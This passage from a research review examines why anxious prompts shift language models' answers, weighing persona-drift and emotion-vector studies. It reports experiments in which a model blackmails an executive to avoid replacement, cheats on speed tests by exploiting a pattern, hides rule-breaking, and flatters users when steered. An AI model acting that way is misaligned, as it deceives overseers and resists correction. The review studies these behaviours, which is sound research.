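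Two studies that did not use an anxious prime found that traits shifted in clusters, though the clusters in the second were small. In *Bad company corrupts good morals* (2026), long first-person narratives made models' answers more cynical, hostile, emotionally detached and manipulative, and less empathetic, although different models drifted in different ways. *PTCBENCH* (2026) placed models in everyday settings and gave them personality questionnaires. In domestic or service settings, GPT-4o-mini and gpt-oss-120B scored up to 5 points higher on neuroticism and often about 2 points lower on conscientiousness.

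The account also predicts that reminding the model of its role should shrink the effect. The best evidence comes from programming. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that 17 of 23 models became at least 0.3 points less Assistant-like, on a scale from 0 to 3, over long coding sessions. When they then inserted a reminder of about 78 tokens, nearly all the models returned to the top of the scale.

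This result gives only limited support to the persona explanation. The reminder included the sentence "You don't have aesthetic preferences", and one of the test questions asked about the models' favourite programming language, so the models may just have been following an instruction. Repeating the task's instructions worked as well on the same questions. On separate tests of output format, a control text that did not mention the Assistant worked as well as the reminder. Ding and colleagues conclude that the reminder acts as a general reset. The size of the original drift also depended on which model did the scoring, and in the larger follow-up the scores from some models showed drift where those from others showed the reverse.

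An anxiety experiment would need a reminder that names the model's role without mentioning feelings, since a model told that it has no emotions will naturally deny being tense. It would also need a control text of the same length. Nobody seems to have run this experiment, though the original GPT-4 study contains a hint. Of the five relaxation exercises, the one that GPT wrote to suit a chatbot lowered the anxiety score most, and a text addressed to a chatbot also reminds the model of its role. But it is one text out of five, and it may simply have been more soothing.

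Finally, the effect should be larger the further the prompt moves the model from the Assistant. Lu and colleagues tested this for harmful behaviour by giving models one of 275 roles in the first turn and a harmful request in the second. The further the first answer was from the Assistant, the more often the models complied, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. The correlations are only moderate because direction matters as well as distance. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Likewise, an anxious prime should raise anxiety scores only if it moves the model towards an anxious character.

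No one appears to have published a measurement of a model's position on the Assistant Axis after a standard anxiety prime, although the experiment would be easy to run. Schulz and Scheuber reproduced the rise in anxiety scores in Llama 3.3 70B, among other models, and Lu and colleagues have already located the Assistant Axis in that model. Researchers could measure its position on the axis after each trauma narrative and check whether the narratives that raise the score most also move the model furthest.

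Any comparison of the two measures would have to allow for their overlap. Calmness is one of the traits at the Assistant's end of the map, so a less calm model may count as less Assistant-like even if it is still playing the Assistant. Removing the calmness component of the axis before taking the reading would help to avoid this.

### Can the Assistant itself be anxious?

The main objection to this explanation is that a model may be able to give anxious answers while still playing the Assistant. A nurse who has had a frightening shift may be more hesitant and suspicious than usual for the rest of the day, but is still the same person. Similarly, a prime might change the Assistant's mood without changing the character.

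There is good evidence that the Assistant can express distress. Marks and colleagues point to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon and seemed to reason worse when it did. They know of nothing in Claude's post-training that would directly reward it for expressing emotions of its own, and suggest that the model predicts what a human in the Assistant's position would feel. *Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) compared Gemma with its base model and found that post-training can make an Assistant more prone to distress.

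A model can also represent fear without losing its role. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message from a user who felt great after taking Tylenol and wanted to take more. When they raised the dose in the message from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the reading for "terrified" rose just before the reply. A good assistant should show concern in that situation, so the higher reading is no reason to think a different character had taken over.

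Danilov and colleagues found that the characters a model plays keep much of the Assistant, so the idea of one character replacing another is too simple. A component that makes the model validate the user's feelings was active in at least 99.5 per cent of samples for all four characters, including a dog. Marks and colleagues do not claim that the Assistant is a single consistent persona. If the Assistant is a range of possible characters, some more nervous than others, then "an anxious Assistant" and "a shift to another persona" may describe the same change.

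If any change in manner counts as a new persona, every priming effect is a persona shift by definition, and no experiment could refute the account. To be testable, the account has to claim that the prime changes traits that anxiety alone would not, such as whether the model calls itself an AI, how it treats harmful requests, or its position on the Assistant Axis once calmness is removed. If only the anxiety reading rises, the prime has changed the Assistant's state, which fits the functional-state account better.

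Activation capping, a method Lu and colleagues developed to prevent drift, offers a more direct test. Whenever a model's position on the Assistant Axis falls below a typical value, capping raises it to that value without changing the rest of the activations. In Qwen and Llama, it cut harmful answers to prompts that assign a harmful persona by nearly 60 per cent, with no overall loss on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and emotional intelligence. A researcher could give a capped model a trauma narrative and then the anxiety questionnaire. If the score stayed near baseline, the effect would depend on the model's distance from the Assistant, provided that the capped direction did not include calmness. If the score rose as usual, that would count against the persona-shift account, because the model would be giving anxious answers while still the Assistant.

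## Explanation three: an internal state that works like an emotion

According to the functional-state account, the prime changes an internal variable that corresponds to something like fear or calm, and that variable affects how the model answers many kinds of question. A nervous Assistant may be the same character as a calm one, just as a nurse is the same person before and after a frightening shift. Because this is a claim about causes inside the network, supporting it requires a definition of emotion that a network could in principle meet, and evidence that some network meets it.

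### A state defined by what it does

A functional definition identifies a thing by its causes and effects, and leaves open what the thing consists of and whether it feels like anything. In her Transmitter essay *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?*, the neuroscientist Nicole Rust uses memory as an example. For a person, remembering is an experience, but a laptop's memory is only its capacity to store information and return it later, and nobody supposes that the laptop experiences anything. Defined functionally, an emotion is a state that certain situations cause and that changes behaviour in certain ways.

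Biologists need such a definition because animals cannot report their feelings. In *A Framework for Studying Emotions Across Phylogeny*, Anderson and Adolphs (2014) define an emotion as a state of the central nervous system, triggered by particular stimuli, that causes behaviour and changes in the body and in thinking. In people the state also produces a feeling, which Anderson and Adolphs treat as an effect of the state and not as part of it.

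Many psychologists disagree that an emotion is an internal state that causes expressions and feelings. Some count the expressions and feelings as parts of the emotion, and in 1884 William James argued that the feeling comes last, so a person feels afraid because they run from the bear. Anderson and Adolphs reply that observation alone cannot settle which comes first. In animals, researchers can switch on the neurons that encode a state and see whether the behaviour follows. Steering allows a similar experiment on a language model.

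A reflex also turns a stimulus into behaviour, but it connects one kind of input to one fixed response. Adolphs (2026), in *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression*, gives the escape circuits of crayfish and squid as examples. In an emotion, many inputs lead to one state, and that state leads to many effects, an arrangement he calls "fan-in/fan-out". In a mouse, for example, an approaching shadow and the alarm calls of other mice raise the same threat signal. The signal may make the mouse freeze or run, depending on how close it is to a hiding place.

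For anxiety priming, the account amounts to these claims:

1. Many different situations, such as a trauma narrative, an eviction notice or a program that keeps failing its tests, raise the same internal variable.
2. That variable influences the model's answers on many tasks, including tasks unrelated to the situation.
3. Changing the variable directly, while the text stays the same, changes the answers in the same way.

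The definition does not rule out machines. Anderson and Adolphs write that a robot programmed to imitate emotional behaviour does not have emotions unless it also has a central state that causes the behaviour. They add that engineers may one day be able to build approximations of such states in a computer.

### Four criteria from animal research

Fruit flies and worms may not have fear or anger as people know them, so Anderson and Adolphs looked for properties that all emotions share. They describe four, and each has a counterpart in priming experiments.

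| Criterion | Meaning | Example in animals | Counterpart in priming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalability | The state comes in degrees | Prey freezes when a predator is far away and flees when it is close | Dose-response |
| Valence | The state is positive or negative, and opposite states produce opposite behaviour | An animal approaches one smell and withdraws from another | Anxious and relaxing texts move answers in opposite directions |
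| Persistence | The state outlasts its cause | Fruit flies stay more active after repeated puffs of air | Persistence |
| Generalization | A state that arises in one setting affects responses in another | Honeybees that researchers have shaken respond more pessimistically to an ambiguous smell | Transfer |

*Behavioural and neurogenetic evidence for emotion primitives in the fruit fly Drosophila* applies these criteria in an experiment that closely resembles priming. The researchers isolated flies, deprived them of mating, or shook them, then watched how they moved in an open arena, in most cases after the treatment had ended. Longer treatment changed the movement more, which they interpret as scalability. The change also appeared after the treatment, which suggests persistence.

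Scalability allows for abrupt changes in behavior, such as a mouse switching from freezing to running. A stronger prime could therefore change the kind of answer as well as its size. Adolphs also reserves the word "emotion" for brief states directed at something in the environment, and he attributes many of the slower effects on decisions to moods and similar states. By that standard, an anxious prime that changes a later shopping decision has induced something more like a mood.

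The four criteria alone cannot settle the question for a language model. Human writing describes fears that grow, last and affect other matters, so a model that predicts such writing well enough would show all four properties in its answers. Anderson and Adolphs treat such behaviour as a starting point, after which researchers should find the internal state that causes it and intervene on that state. The most thorough attempt to do this in a language model is the study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Sofroniew and colleagues.

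### Extracting emotion vectors from stories

The researchers began with 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, they had Claude write 12 one-paragraph stories on each of 100 topics, such as a delayed flight or a letter hidden in a used book. This produced about 205,000 stories. They told Claude not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so a story about fear had to convey it through actions, dialogue, bodily sensations and circumstances.

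They then ran the stories through the model and recorded its activations from the fiftieth token onwards, when the emotion should have become apparent. The vector for an emotion is the average over its stories minus the average over all emotions:

v(emotion) = mean(activations, stories with that emotion) − mean(activations, stories with any emotion)

The subtraction removes what all the stories have in common, such as being short fiction. The vectors still sometimes responded to content unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers found the main directions along which the model's activations vary in neutral conversations and removed those directions from every vector.

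In a large collection of ordinary documents, each vector activated most strongly on passages that illustrated its emotion. The vector for "nervous" also raised the probability of tokens related to "nervous" and "anxiety". Most of the later experiments read the vectors about two-thirds of the way through the network, where they seem to represent the emotion relevant to the text the model is about to write.

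Averaged word vectors can also tell emotions apart, so a model could pass these checks just by registering emotional vocabulary. The Tylenol test is stronger evidence, because the safe and dangerous versions of the message differed only in the number given for the dose. The two versions gave similar readings in the early layers. The reading for "terrified" rose only in the later layers, after the model had combined the number with the rest of the message.

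The vectors for fear and anxiety point in similar directions, and those for joy and sadness point in roughly opposite ones. The main axis of variation correlates at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are, and the second at 0.66 with their ratings of arousal. Sofroniew and colleagues regard this as a sanity check and expect that simpler word representations would be arranged in much the same way.

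The variety of situations that activate a single vector is more relevant to the first claim. The "desperate" vector activated in response to a user who had lost a job and received an eviction notice. It also activated when Claude, deep into a programming session, noted that it had used 501,000 tokens and had to be efficient, and when its attempts at a programming task kept failing. These situations share few words, but a person might feel desperate in each of them.

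### Emotion vectors and preferences between tasks

To test whether the vectors influence choices, the researchers wrote 64 activities, from rewarding ones to crimes, and asked the model to choose one activity from every possible pair. They converted the choices into Elo scores, the system that ranks chess players by their wins and losses. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583.

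They then asked the model how it would feel about each activity and measured all the emotion vectors while it processed the description. Across the 64 activities, the reading for "blissful" correlated with the Elo score at 0.71 and the reading for "hostile" at −0.74. These correlations could arise even if the vectors had no causal role, since pleasant activities usually have pleasant descriptions.

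The steering experiment addresses that problem. The researchers divided the activities into two equal groups, then repeated all the comparisons, adding an emotion vector to the activations only while the model read the activities in one group. Steering with "blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity 212 points above its rival wins about 77 per cent of comparisons, and one 303 points below loses about 85 per cent. The researchers repeated this with 35 vectors. The more closely an emotion's readings had matched the original preferences, the more steering with that emotion changed those preferences (r = 0.85).

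This supports the third claim, but the intervention acted on the model's reading of the options. Steering with "hostile" may make an activity look hostile without putting the model in a hostile state. An anxious prime is different because the narrative comes before the options and is unrelated to them, so the experiments in which the researchers steered the model throughout a task are closer to priming.

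### Blackmail and cheating

The best known of these is a simulation in which Claude plays Alex, an email assistant at an invented company. From the company's emails, Alex learns that a new AI system will soon replace it and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the replacement, is having an affair. Alex can either do nothing or threaten to reveal the affair unless Kyle stops the replacement.

The experiment used an earlier snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version too often identified the scenario as a test and never blackmailed anyone. The 22 per cent blackmail rate without steering therefore does not apply to the released model.

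Sofroniew and colleagues ran six versions of the scenario 50 times each. Versions that led to more blackmail tended to have higher readings for "desperate" and lower readings for "calm" before the model began to reply. They then steered the model throughout the task by adding or subtracting a vector 5 per cent as large as the model's typical activations (a strength of 0.05). The table gives the results for one version of the scenario and for a programming task in which the model could cheat.

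| Steering (strength 0.05) | Runs with blackmail | Runs with cheating on the programming task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

The rise to 72 per cent is more informative than the fall to zero. Steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" also reduced blackmail, so quite different changes can disrupt this behaviour, and researchers can learn little about a particular vector from a reduction. Since both reduced it, a general shift towards good or bad feeling does not explain the increase, which depended on which negative emotion the researchers used.

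The result for "nervous" is harder to apply to anxiety priming. Steering away from the "nervous" vector increased blackmail, and the model's reasoning became confident, with few moral reservations. In this scenario, nervousness seems to restrain the model, while desperation seems to push it towards the threat. A text that people would ordinarily call anxious may suggest either state, so this explanation cannot predict how a trauma narrative will change behaviour until someone measures which vectors the narrative raises.

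Sofroniew and colleagues did not test a trauma narrative with an anxiety questionnaire, but Schulz and Scheuber found the usual rise in anxiety scores in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic has already extracted vectors for "anxious", "tense" and "nervous" from that model, so it could run the same narratives through the model and read those vectors. Outside researchers cannot do this because the model's weights are not public.

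In the programming task, the model had to write a function that adds up a list of numbers fast enough to pass a set of speed tests. An honest solution was about five times too slow for the largest test. The numbers in every test list happened to be evenly spaced, so the model could pass by checking a few entries and applying a formula that works for such lists but gives the wrong sum for most others.

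When the researchers steered towards "desperate", the model took this shortcut every time. In the transcript they examined, it methodically went through the tests, found the pattern and wrote the formula, with no visible sign of emotion. When they steered away from "calm", it cheated just as often, but its output included outbursts in capital letters and a question about whether it was supposed to cheat.

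The calm transcript matters because the state was present without showing in the text. A reader of the transcript, or a researcher using a questionnaire, could therefore miss it. A simple version of text imitation, in which desperate words make further desperate words likely, does not explain why the model cheated while writing composed prose. But the result does not rule out a more sophisticated version, in which the network represents the writer's condition, because a writer who knows how desperate people act could also portray one who hides it.

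Steering towards the "calm", "happy" or "loving" vectors also made the model agree too readily with users' implausible claims, and steering away from them made it harsher. When a user claimed that their paintings predicted disasters, the unsteered model politely disagreed. With "loving" added, it encouraged the belief, and with "calm" subtracted, it insisted in capitals that the user see a psychiatrist. The same "calm" vector therefore affected blackmail, cheating and flattery, which fits the second claim.

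### The same vectors for every character

The word "emotion" suggests a state that belongs to somebody, but the vectors do not seem to belong to the Assistant in particular. To test this, Sofroniew and colleagues had a model write dialogues between a person and an AI, and chose each speaker's emotion at random. They could then extract four sets of vectors: the person's emotion and the AI's emotion, each while the person speaks and while the AI speaks.

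The model represented the current speaker's emotion along almost the same direction whether the speaker was the person or the AI. It represented the other speaker's emotion along a second direction, also shared by both and nearly at right angles to the first. The pattern did not change when the researchers renamed the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2". The model therefore distinguishes the current speaker from the other speaker, and represents their emotions in the same way for a user, the Assistant and a character in a novel. The researchers cannot rule out a separate representation for the Assistant that their method missed.

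In the blackmail scenario, for example, the vector for "desperate" rose for two different characters. It rose for Kyle while the model read his pleading email about his affair, and later for Alex while Alex worked out how to prevent its own replacement.

High readings during a trauma narrative would therefore show only that the model understands that the narrator is afraid. For the functional-state account to hold, the vector must be active while the model writes its own answers. In eight conversations designed so that the user's emotion differed from the one the Assistant should express, readings at the end of the user's message had almost no correlation (0.11) with readings just before the reply. For instance, when a user was nervous about AI, the model prepared a caring answer instead of a nervous one.

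This is evidence against simple contagion, in which the user's fear becomes the Assistant's fear, at least for short messages in one model. An anxiety questionnaire differs because the model has to describe itself straight after the narrative and has no one to comfort. The researchers also found no sign that the vectors continuously represent a character's mood, so the model may have to reconstruct the emotion from the context each time it is relevant.

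### An inheritance from pretraining

Sofroniew and colleagues also compared the model before and after post-training. They gave both versions neutral questions and emotionally difficult ones, such as a user asking how Claude feels about Anthropic withdrawing it, and measured how active each emotion vector was just before the reply. Across the emotions, the two versions' activations correlated at 0.83 on the neutral prompts and 0.67 on the difficult ones.

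These figures support the view that the vectors are largely a product of pretraining, but post-training may also have had an effect. A correlation of 0.67 means the base model's readings account for only about 45 per cent of the variation in the finished model's readings on difficult prompts, compared with 69 per cent on neutral ones. Anxious primes are more like the difficult prompts than the neutral ones. The comparison also assumes each vector means the same thing in both versions of the model, which the researchers consider likely.

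Post-training shifted the readings similarly on both kinds of prompt (r = 0.90). It raised "brooding", "gloomy" and "vulnerable" and lowered "playful", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful". On the question about being withdrawn, the base model's answer expressed no strong fear of being shut down, while the post-trained model's answer described something unsettling about becoming obsolete.

The vectors originate in pretraining, which weakens any suggestion that the Assistant developed emotions of its own. The network learned them in order to predict people and fictional characters, and according to the text-imitation account, priming effects come from the same learning. Sofroniew and colleagues accept this description but reject the conclusion that the vectors are "just" character simulation. The model works by playing the Assistant, so whatever it uses to simulate the Assistant's reactions also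 helps determine what it does. In a plainer summary of the study, they compare the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about the character's feelings affect the performance.

The steering results support this reply. If the model sends a threatening email because it has represented Alex as desperate, the email is the same whether or not the desperation is simulated. The results are less useful for judging whether an anxious prime acts in this way, because they show what the vectors can do when researchers add them, not how strongly an ordinary text activates them.

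### Concepts of emotion or emotions?

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, object that this falls short of functional emotion. They argue that an emotion should interpret situations in a way that depends on context and, in response, reorganise how the whole system processes information. They do not require a body, a face or conscious feeling.

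Goldenberg and Gross find partial support for the first, since Claude does seem to evaluate what a situation means emotionally. But in people, the same event may frighten one person and excite another, and brain imaging has not found that each emotion has its own consistent pattern of activity. They think a single, reliable vector for fear looks more like knowledge of what the word means than like fear.

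This part of the objection is open to question. Averaging over 1,200 stories produces a single vector however much the stories differ, so the vector doesn't show that every instance of fear looks alike inside the model. The objection also depends on a disputed theory of emotion. Anderson and Adolphs hold that particular neural circuits encode emotional states, and on their view researchers should expect to find a consistent internal signature.

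The second function is more important. When people become afraid, their attention narrows to the threat, and they decide faster about it and remember it better. These changes last for a while and affect several systems together. According to Goldenberg and Gross, nothing like this happens in Claude. Each pass through the network performs a fixed sequence of computations, and an emotion vector affects the output in the same way as any other feature of the context.

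The Anthropic study measured what Claude wrote and chose, not how it processed the text, so whether processing changes is still an open question. The sequence of computations is fixed, but the attention weights depend on the activations, so adding a vector to the activations can in principle change which earlier words the model draws on. A researcher could test this by steering a model with the "afraid" vector and measuring whether its attention concentrates on threatening parts of the text.

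There is already some evidence about deliberation, the nearest thing a model has to decision speed. In tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, Anthropic found that negative emotion vectors made the model think longer before acting and take fewer destructive actions, while positive ones had the opposite effect. This is roughly the kind of change in processing that Goldenberg and Gross ask for. However, vectors for personality traits such as perfectionism did the same, so the change is not specific to emotions.

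The critique also makes a small factual error in attributing the rise in blackmail from 22 to 72 per cent to steering towards "desperate" while suppressing "calm". In the original study these were separate manipulations, and suppressing "calm" alone gave 66 per cent. The critique's argument does not depend on this detail.

Much of the dispute is about how much "functional" should imply. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that current models have a limited but real functional organisation of emotion, which meets some of the published conditions for representation but not all. It distinguishes this from an emotional character, meaning a stable and integrated set of emotional dispositions. The functional-state account of anxiety priming needs only the weaker kind of organisation, in which an internal variable shapes answers across tasks. If Goldenberg and Gross are right, the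 account may still explain the priming results, but calling the variable an emotion would exaggerate its resemblance to human fear.

### Emotion or situation?

Another critic accepts that the vectors affect behaviour but questions what they measure. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, suggests that the network mainly represents features of the situation, such as how few options remain, whether anyone is watching and whether an action can be undone. Because people describe such situations in emotional language, a vector built from emotional stories would pick up part of the situation's representation. Steering with the vector would work only where it overlaps with that representation.

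Her main evidence comes from Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview. In one test, the model tried to prove something that has no proof. The reading for "desperate" rose during its honest attempts and fell when it settled on a trivial trick. The readings for "hopeful" and "satisfied" rose as it presented the incorrect result. Peiris considers satisfaction out of place there, since the model had achieved nothing, and thinks the readings track a change from having no way forward to having one. But people also feel relieved when they find a dubious way out of a problem, so an emotional interpretation fits as well.

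She also cites the calm cheating in the Sonnet 4.5 study, arguing that if desperation caused the cheating, more desperation should have produced visibly desperate behaviour. This argument is weaker than it looks, because people in desperate situations can act very calmly. Her more general worry is harder to dismiss. If the account can link positive emotions to reckless destruction, desperation to cheating, and some other emotion to any other bad behaviour, it risks explaining every result after the fact.

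Peiris proposes a test that would avoid this, using episodes in which Mythos Preview broke a rule and then hid what it had done. Anthropic's report analysed these episodes with sparse autoencoders, which break activations into separate components, and found components for concealment and avoiding suspicion. The report gave no emotion readings for these episodes. If the readings stayed flat while the concealment components were strongly active, something other than the emotion vectors would be driving the behaviour. She also reports that, in later Claude models, the emotion readings on preferred tasks correlated more consistently with arousal (0.35 to 0.43) than with pleasantness (−0.14 to 0.22). The close link between pleasant emotions and preferences in Sonnet 4.5 may therefore not hold for later models.

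In anxiety priming, an emotional state and a representation of the situation may differ less than they first appear to. The threat signal that Adolphs describes in mice is a representation of the situation that the brain uses to choose between freezing and running. If an ambush narrative left a model with a lasting representation of danger, that representation would fit the functional-state account reasonably well if it altered the model's answers about money and strangers. Whatever researchers called it, it would not fit if it affected only answers about the ambush.

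### Evidence from open models

In *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) independently confirmed part of this picture in two models with public weights, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. Instead of stories, they used databases of the words that people associate with 26 emotions, in English and Chinese, and identified the components that those words activate. In both models and both languages, the components were organised by pleasantness and arousal. Steering with them changed the emotional tone of the models' writing.

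*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) found the same two dimensions in Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B by comparing the distances between emotion representations. It also describes a study by Sun and colleagues that used text with emotion labels to derive steering vectors for emotions in three smaller Llama and Qwen models. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) presents evidence for such vectors from both words and images, in models that process the two together.

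The results agree across developers and methods, so emotion vectors are unlikely to be peculiar to Claude or to the stories it wrote. But a map organised by pleasantness and arousal is the easiest of these results to obtain, because ordinary word representations may have the same structure. A change of tone is also a much smaller effect than a change of decision, and text imitation predicts it equally well.

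The results most important to the functional-state account, those on blackmail, cheating and preferences, come mainly from Anthropic's work on its own models. Sofroniew and colleagues mention earlier research in which steering with emotion vectors changed one kind of decision, how often a model refused requests. Researchers could test the account on anxiety priming by extracting a vector for "nervous" from an open model such as Llama 3.3 70B, whose anxiety score rises after trauma narratives. They could then subtract the vector while the model answers the questionnaire and does an unrelated task. If the narratives' effects on both shrank together, that would be the first direct evidence that a nervous state links the prime to the answers.

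## Where the three explanations overlap and where their predictions differ

The same formula can express all three explanations. In the mixture formula of the text-imitation account, the prime changes the probability of each value of a hidden quantity, z, and z shapes the answer. The formula doesn't specify what z is. In the text-imitation account, z is a kind of document, such as a soldier's memoir. In the persona account, it is a character that the model might enact, and in the functional-state account, it is the strength of an internal variable, such as an emotion vector.

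More than one explanation can be true of the same answer. When a model reads the ambush story and then agrees that it is tense, it may be predicting what a frightened writer would put, and it may do this by enacting a frightened character whose fear it represents along an emotion vector. Sofroniew and colleagues define a functional emotion as behaviour that is modelled on people under the influence of an emotion and caused by internal representations of the emotion concept. They also treat the Assistant as a character that the model plays, so on their account a functional state would be the state of an enacted character, represented in ways that the network learned from human text.

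The accounts still disagree about three properties of z:

- **How many tasks share it.** The functional-state account needs one variable that affects many tasks. The persona-shift account needs one character behind all the answers, including those that have nothing to do with anxiety. Text imitation makes no such demand, and the z that matters for a questionnaire may be irrelevant to a question about money.
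- **Whom it belongs to.** The fear could be the narrator's, the user's or the Assistant's, or it could attach to a place or an event in the story.
- **Whether it is a cause.** A statistician can calculate the probability of a frightened writer from the text alone, even if no part of the network computes it. On the functional-state account, z has to exist in the activations, and changing it has to change the answers.

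Peiris would read z as the situation that the text describes. Most published results fit both her reading and the emotional one, since both predict that the vectors respond to emotional passages, that steering with them changes behaviour, and that they are arranged by pleasantness and arousal.

### Why a higher questionnaire score settles nothing

All three accounts predict that a model will score higher on an anxiety questionnaire after a trauma narrative, so that result does not help decide between them. It is also unclear what the score measures. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) compared eight small and medium-sized models' ratings of their own wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity with probes for the same states. They generated 100 ten-turn conversations with each model and asked it for a rating at every turn, such as how happy it was from 0 to 9, without leaving the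 question in the conversation.

Probe readings taken before the question explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in the ratings, even in the cases with a reliable positive link. Readings taken after the question, just as the model began its answer, explained 13.6 per cent in the cases where they had such a link. The question itself moved the readings by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and a question about the length of the previous reply moved them just as far. An item like "I am tense" may therefore disturb the state it is meant to measure.

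The ratings were also unspecific. A rating followed its own probe more closely than the other three probes in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state. A model's rating of itself was almost as strongly related to its rating of the user as to its rating of "the assistant" in the third person. Still, steering along a probe changed the matching rating in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations, so the ratings do depend on something internal. Anxiety was not one of the four states. No model had more than 27 billion parameters, but within that range larger models' ratings were no more specific than those of smaller models.

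### Do models' reports depend on their internal states?

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, count a self-report as introspective only if it is accurate and the internal state it describes helped to cause it. Most descriptions that models give of themselves fail this standard. When they asked Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process, the description included reading the poem aloud several times, most likely in imitation of human accounts of writing. Gemini also correctly inferred from the consistency of its recent answers that its temperature, a setting for how random its word choices are, was low. Comșa and Shanahan accept this second report as a minimal case of introspection.

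*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets a stricter standard. A model's report of its state must be accurate and must depend on that state. The state must not influence the report through text the model has already produced, and the model must register the state before putting it into words. Gemini's guess about its temperature would fail this standard, and so would a model that concluded it was tense because it noticed agitation in its earlier replies. A model that rates itself as tense because it has just read about an ambush meets neither standard, since the story alone is enough to produce the rating.

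To test for introspection, Lindsey injected a known concept into a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. When he injected a vector for text in capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought related to loudness or shouting, before it had written anything from which it could have inferred this. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 detected and identified the injected concept in about 20 per cent of trials.

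Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, replicated the detection of injected concepts in large open models, but found that the models could often detect a change without being able to identify it. They tended to guess a common, concrete concept instead. A questionnaire limited to tension and calm might turn such a vague signal into an anxiety score. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that models detect injected concepts best when they answer as a post-trained assistant, so the persona also matters.

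Researchers have also steered models towards an emotion and asked them to report their state. In *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (2026), Qwen2.5 models chose a label for their current state from six emotions and "neutral" while researchers steered one layer at a time. Steering towards anger or happiness made the matching label the most probable at up to 29 of the 88 layers. Steering towards fear, the emotion closest to anxiety, did so at no more than 7.

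Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, ran a more thorough version with pain, sadness and fear in three Llama and Qwen models. He added a vector while the model read a neutral task and wrote its answer, then asked in a new turn whether anything had changed and what. Since steering also changes the text of the answer, he put the same question to a model that saw only that text, without the vector. In 106 of 108 conditions in the two smaller models, the hidden state improved the reports by less than 2.5 percentage points over the text alone. The largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, never named the injected pain in 2,880 trials.

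The state was nevertheless present, since a probe at the point where the model began its report distinguished pain from sadness with at least 98 per cent accuracy. After extra training, the models reported the injected state correctly in nearly every case. The state also affected choices. When Ferrara had Qwen2.5-32B choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in at least 80 per cent of trials under the pain vector and in at most 29 per cent under the sadness vector.

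The result for pain partly depends on whether "pain" is the right name for the vector. Steering with it made Llama's sentences about itself guilty and self-critical, and none of them contained a word for physical pain. The results for fear are more mixed. When Ferrara kept the fear vector active during the question and the answer, Qwen2.5-7B named fear in 37.2 per cent of its reports about itself, but in only 7.5 per cent of its judgements of a neutral passage by someone else. This gap appeared only at a high steering strength, where many reports were no longer proper answers. Sadness and fear showed such a gap in 6 of 20 tests.

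Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, saw a mismatch between what a model said about itself and what it did in the same reply. They steered OLMo-2-32B and gave it a tool that cancelled the steering. The model used the tool on about 35 per cent of turns when the steering was strongly negative, compared with 4 to 5 per cent when it was positive and about 7 per cent for random directions. In one of these turns, the model called the tool while writing that, as an AI, it had no personal experiences.

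These results weaken the questionnaire as evidence both for and against a functional emotional state. A model can score as anxious by drawing on the text of the prime without being in an anxious state, and it can be in a state that changes its choices without reporting it. To find out whether a prime induces a functional state, researchers need to measure the state some other way and test how it affects behaviour.

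### Screening off

Causal mediation analysis is a statistical method for estimating how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Here the treatment is the prime, and the intermediate variable is the model's measured state:

model behaviour = a + b × state + c × prime wording

In a comparison of two primes, the wording is coded 0 for one and 1 for the other. The number b is the change in behaviour for each extra point of the state, and c is the difference in behaviour between the primes that remains after accounting for the state. If c is zero, the state screens off the prime, meaning that the wording gives no further information about the behaviour once the state is known. On the functional-state account, the prime affects unrelated tasks only by setting the state, so c should be close to zero on every such task.

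Suppose a researcher writes two stories, one about an ambush and one about waiting for a biopsy result, each in a mild and a strong version. She measures the model's anxiety with a probe and asks it to decide what share of some savings to keep in a safe account and to rate how suspicious a stranger seems, from 0 to 100.

| Prime (invented numbers) | Anxiety reading | Savings kept safe | Suspicion of the stranger |
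|---|---|---|---|
| Ambush, mild | 2 | 52% | 28 |
| Ambush, strong | 5 | 70% | 40 |
| Biopsy, mild | 2 | 52% | 13 |
| Biopsy, strong | 5 | 70% | 25 |

The two strong stories, the ambush and the biopsy, share hardly any words but produce the same anxiety reading. For the savings, a = 40, b = 6 and c = 0, so the anxiety reading accounts for the whole effect. For the stranger, a = 20, b = 4 and c = −15. Suspicion rises with anxiety after either story, but at equal anxiety the model is 15 points more suspicious after the ambush than after the biopsy. Text imitation easily explains this difference, since strangers attack people in ambush stories but not in stories set in hospital waiting rooms.

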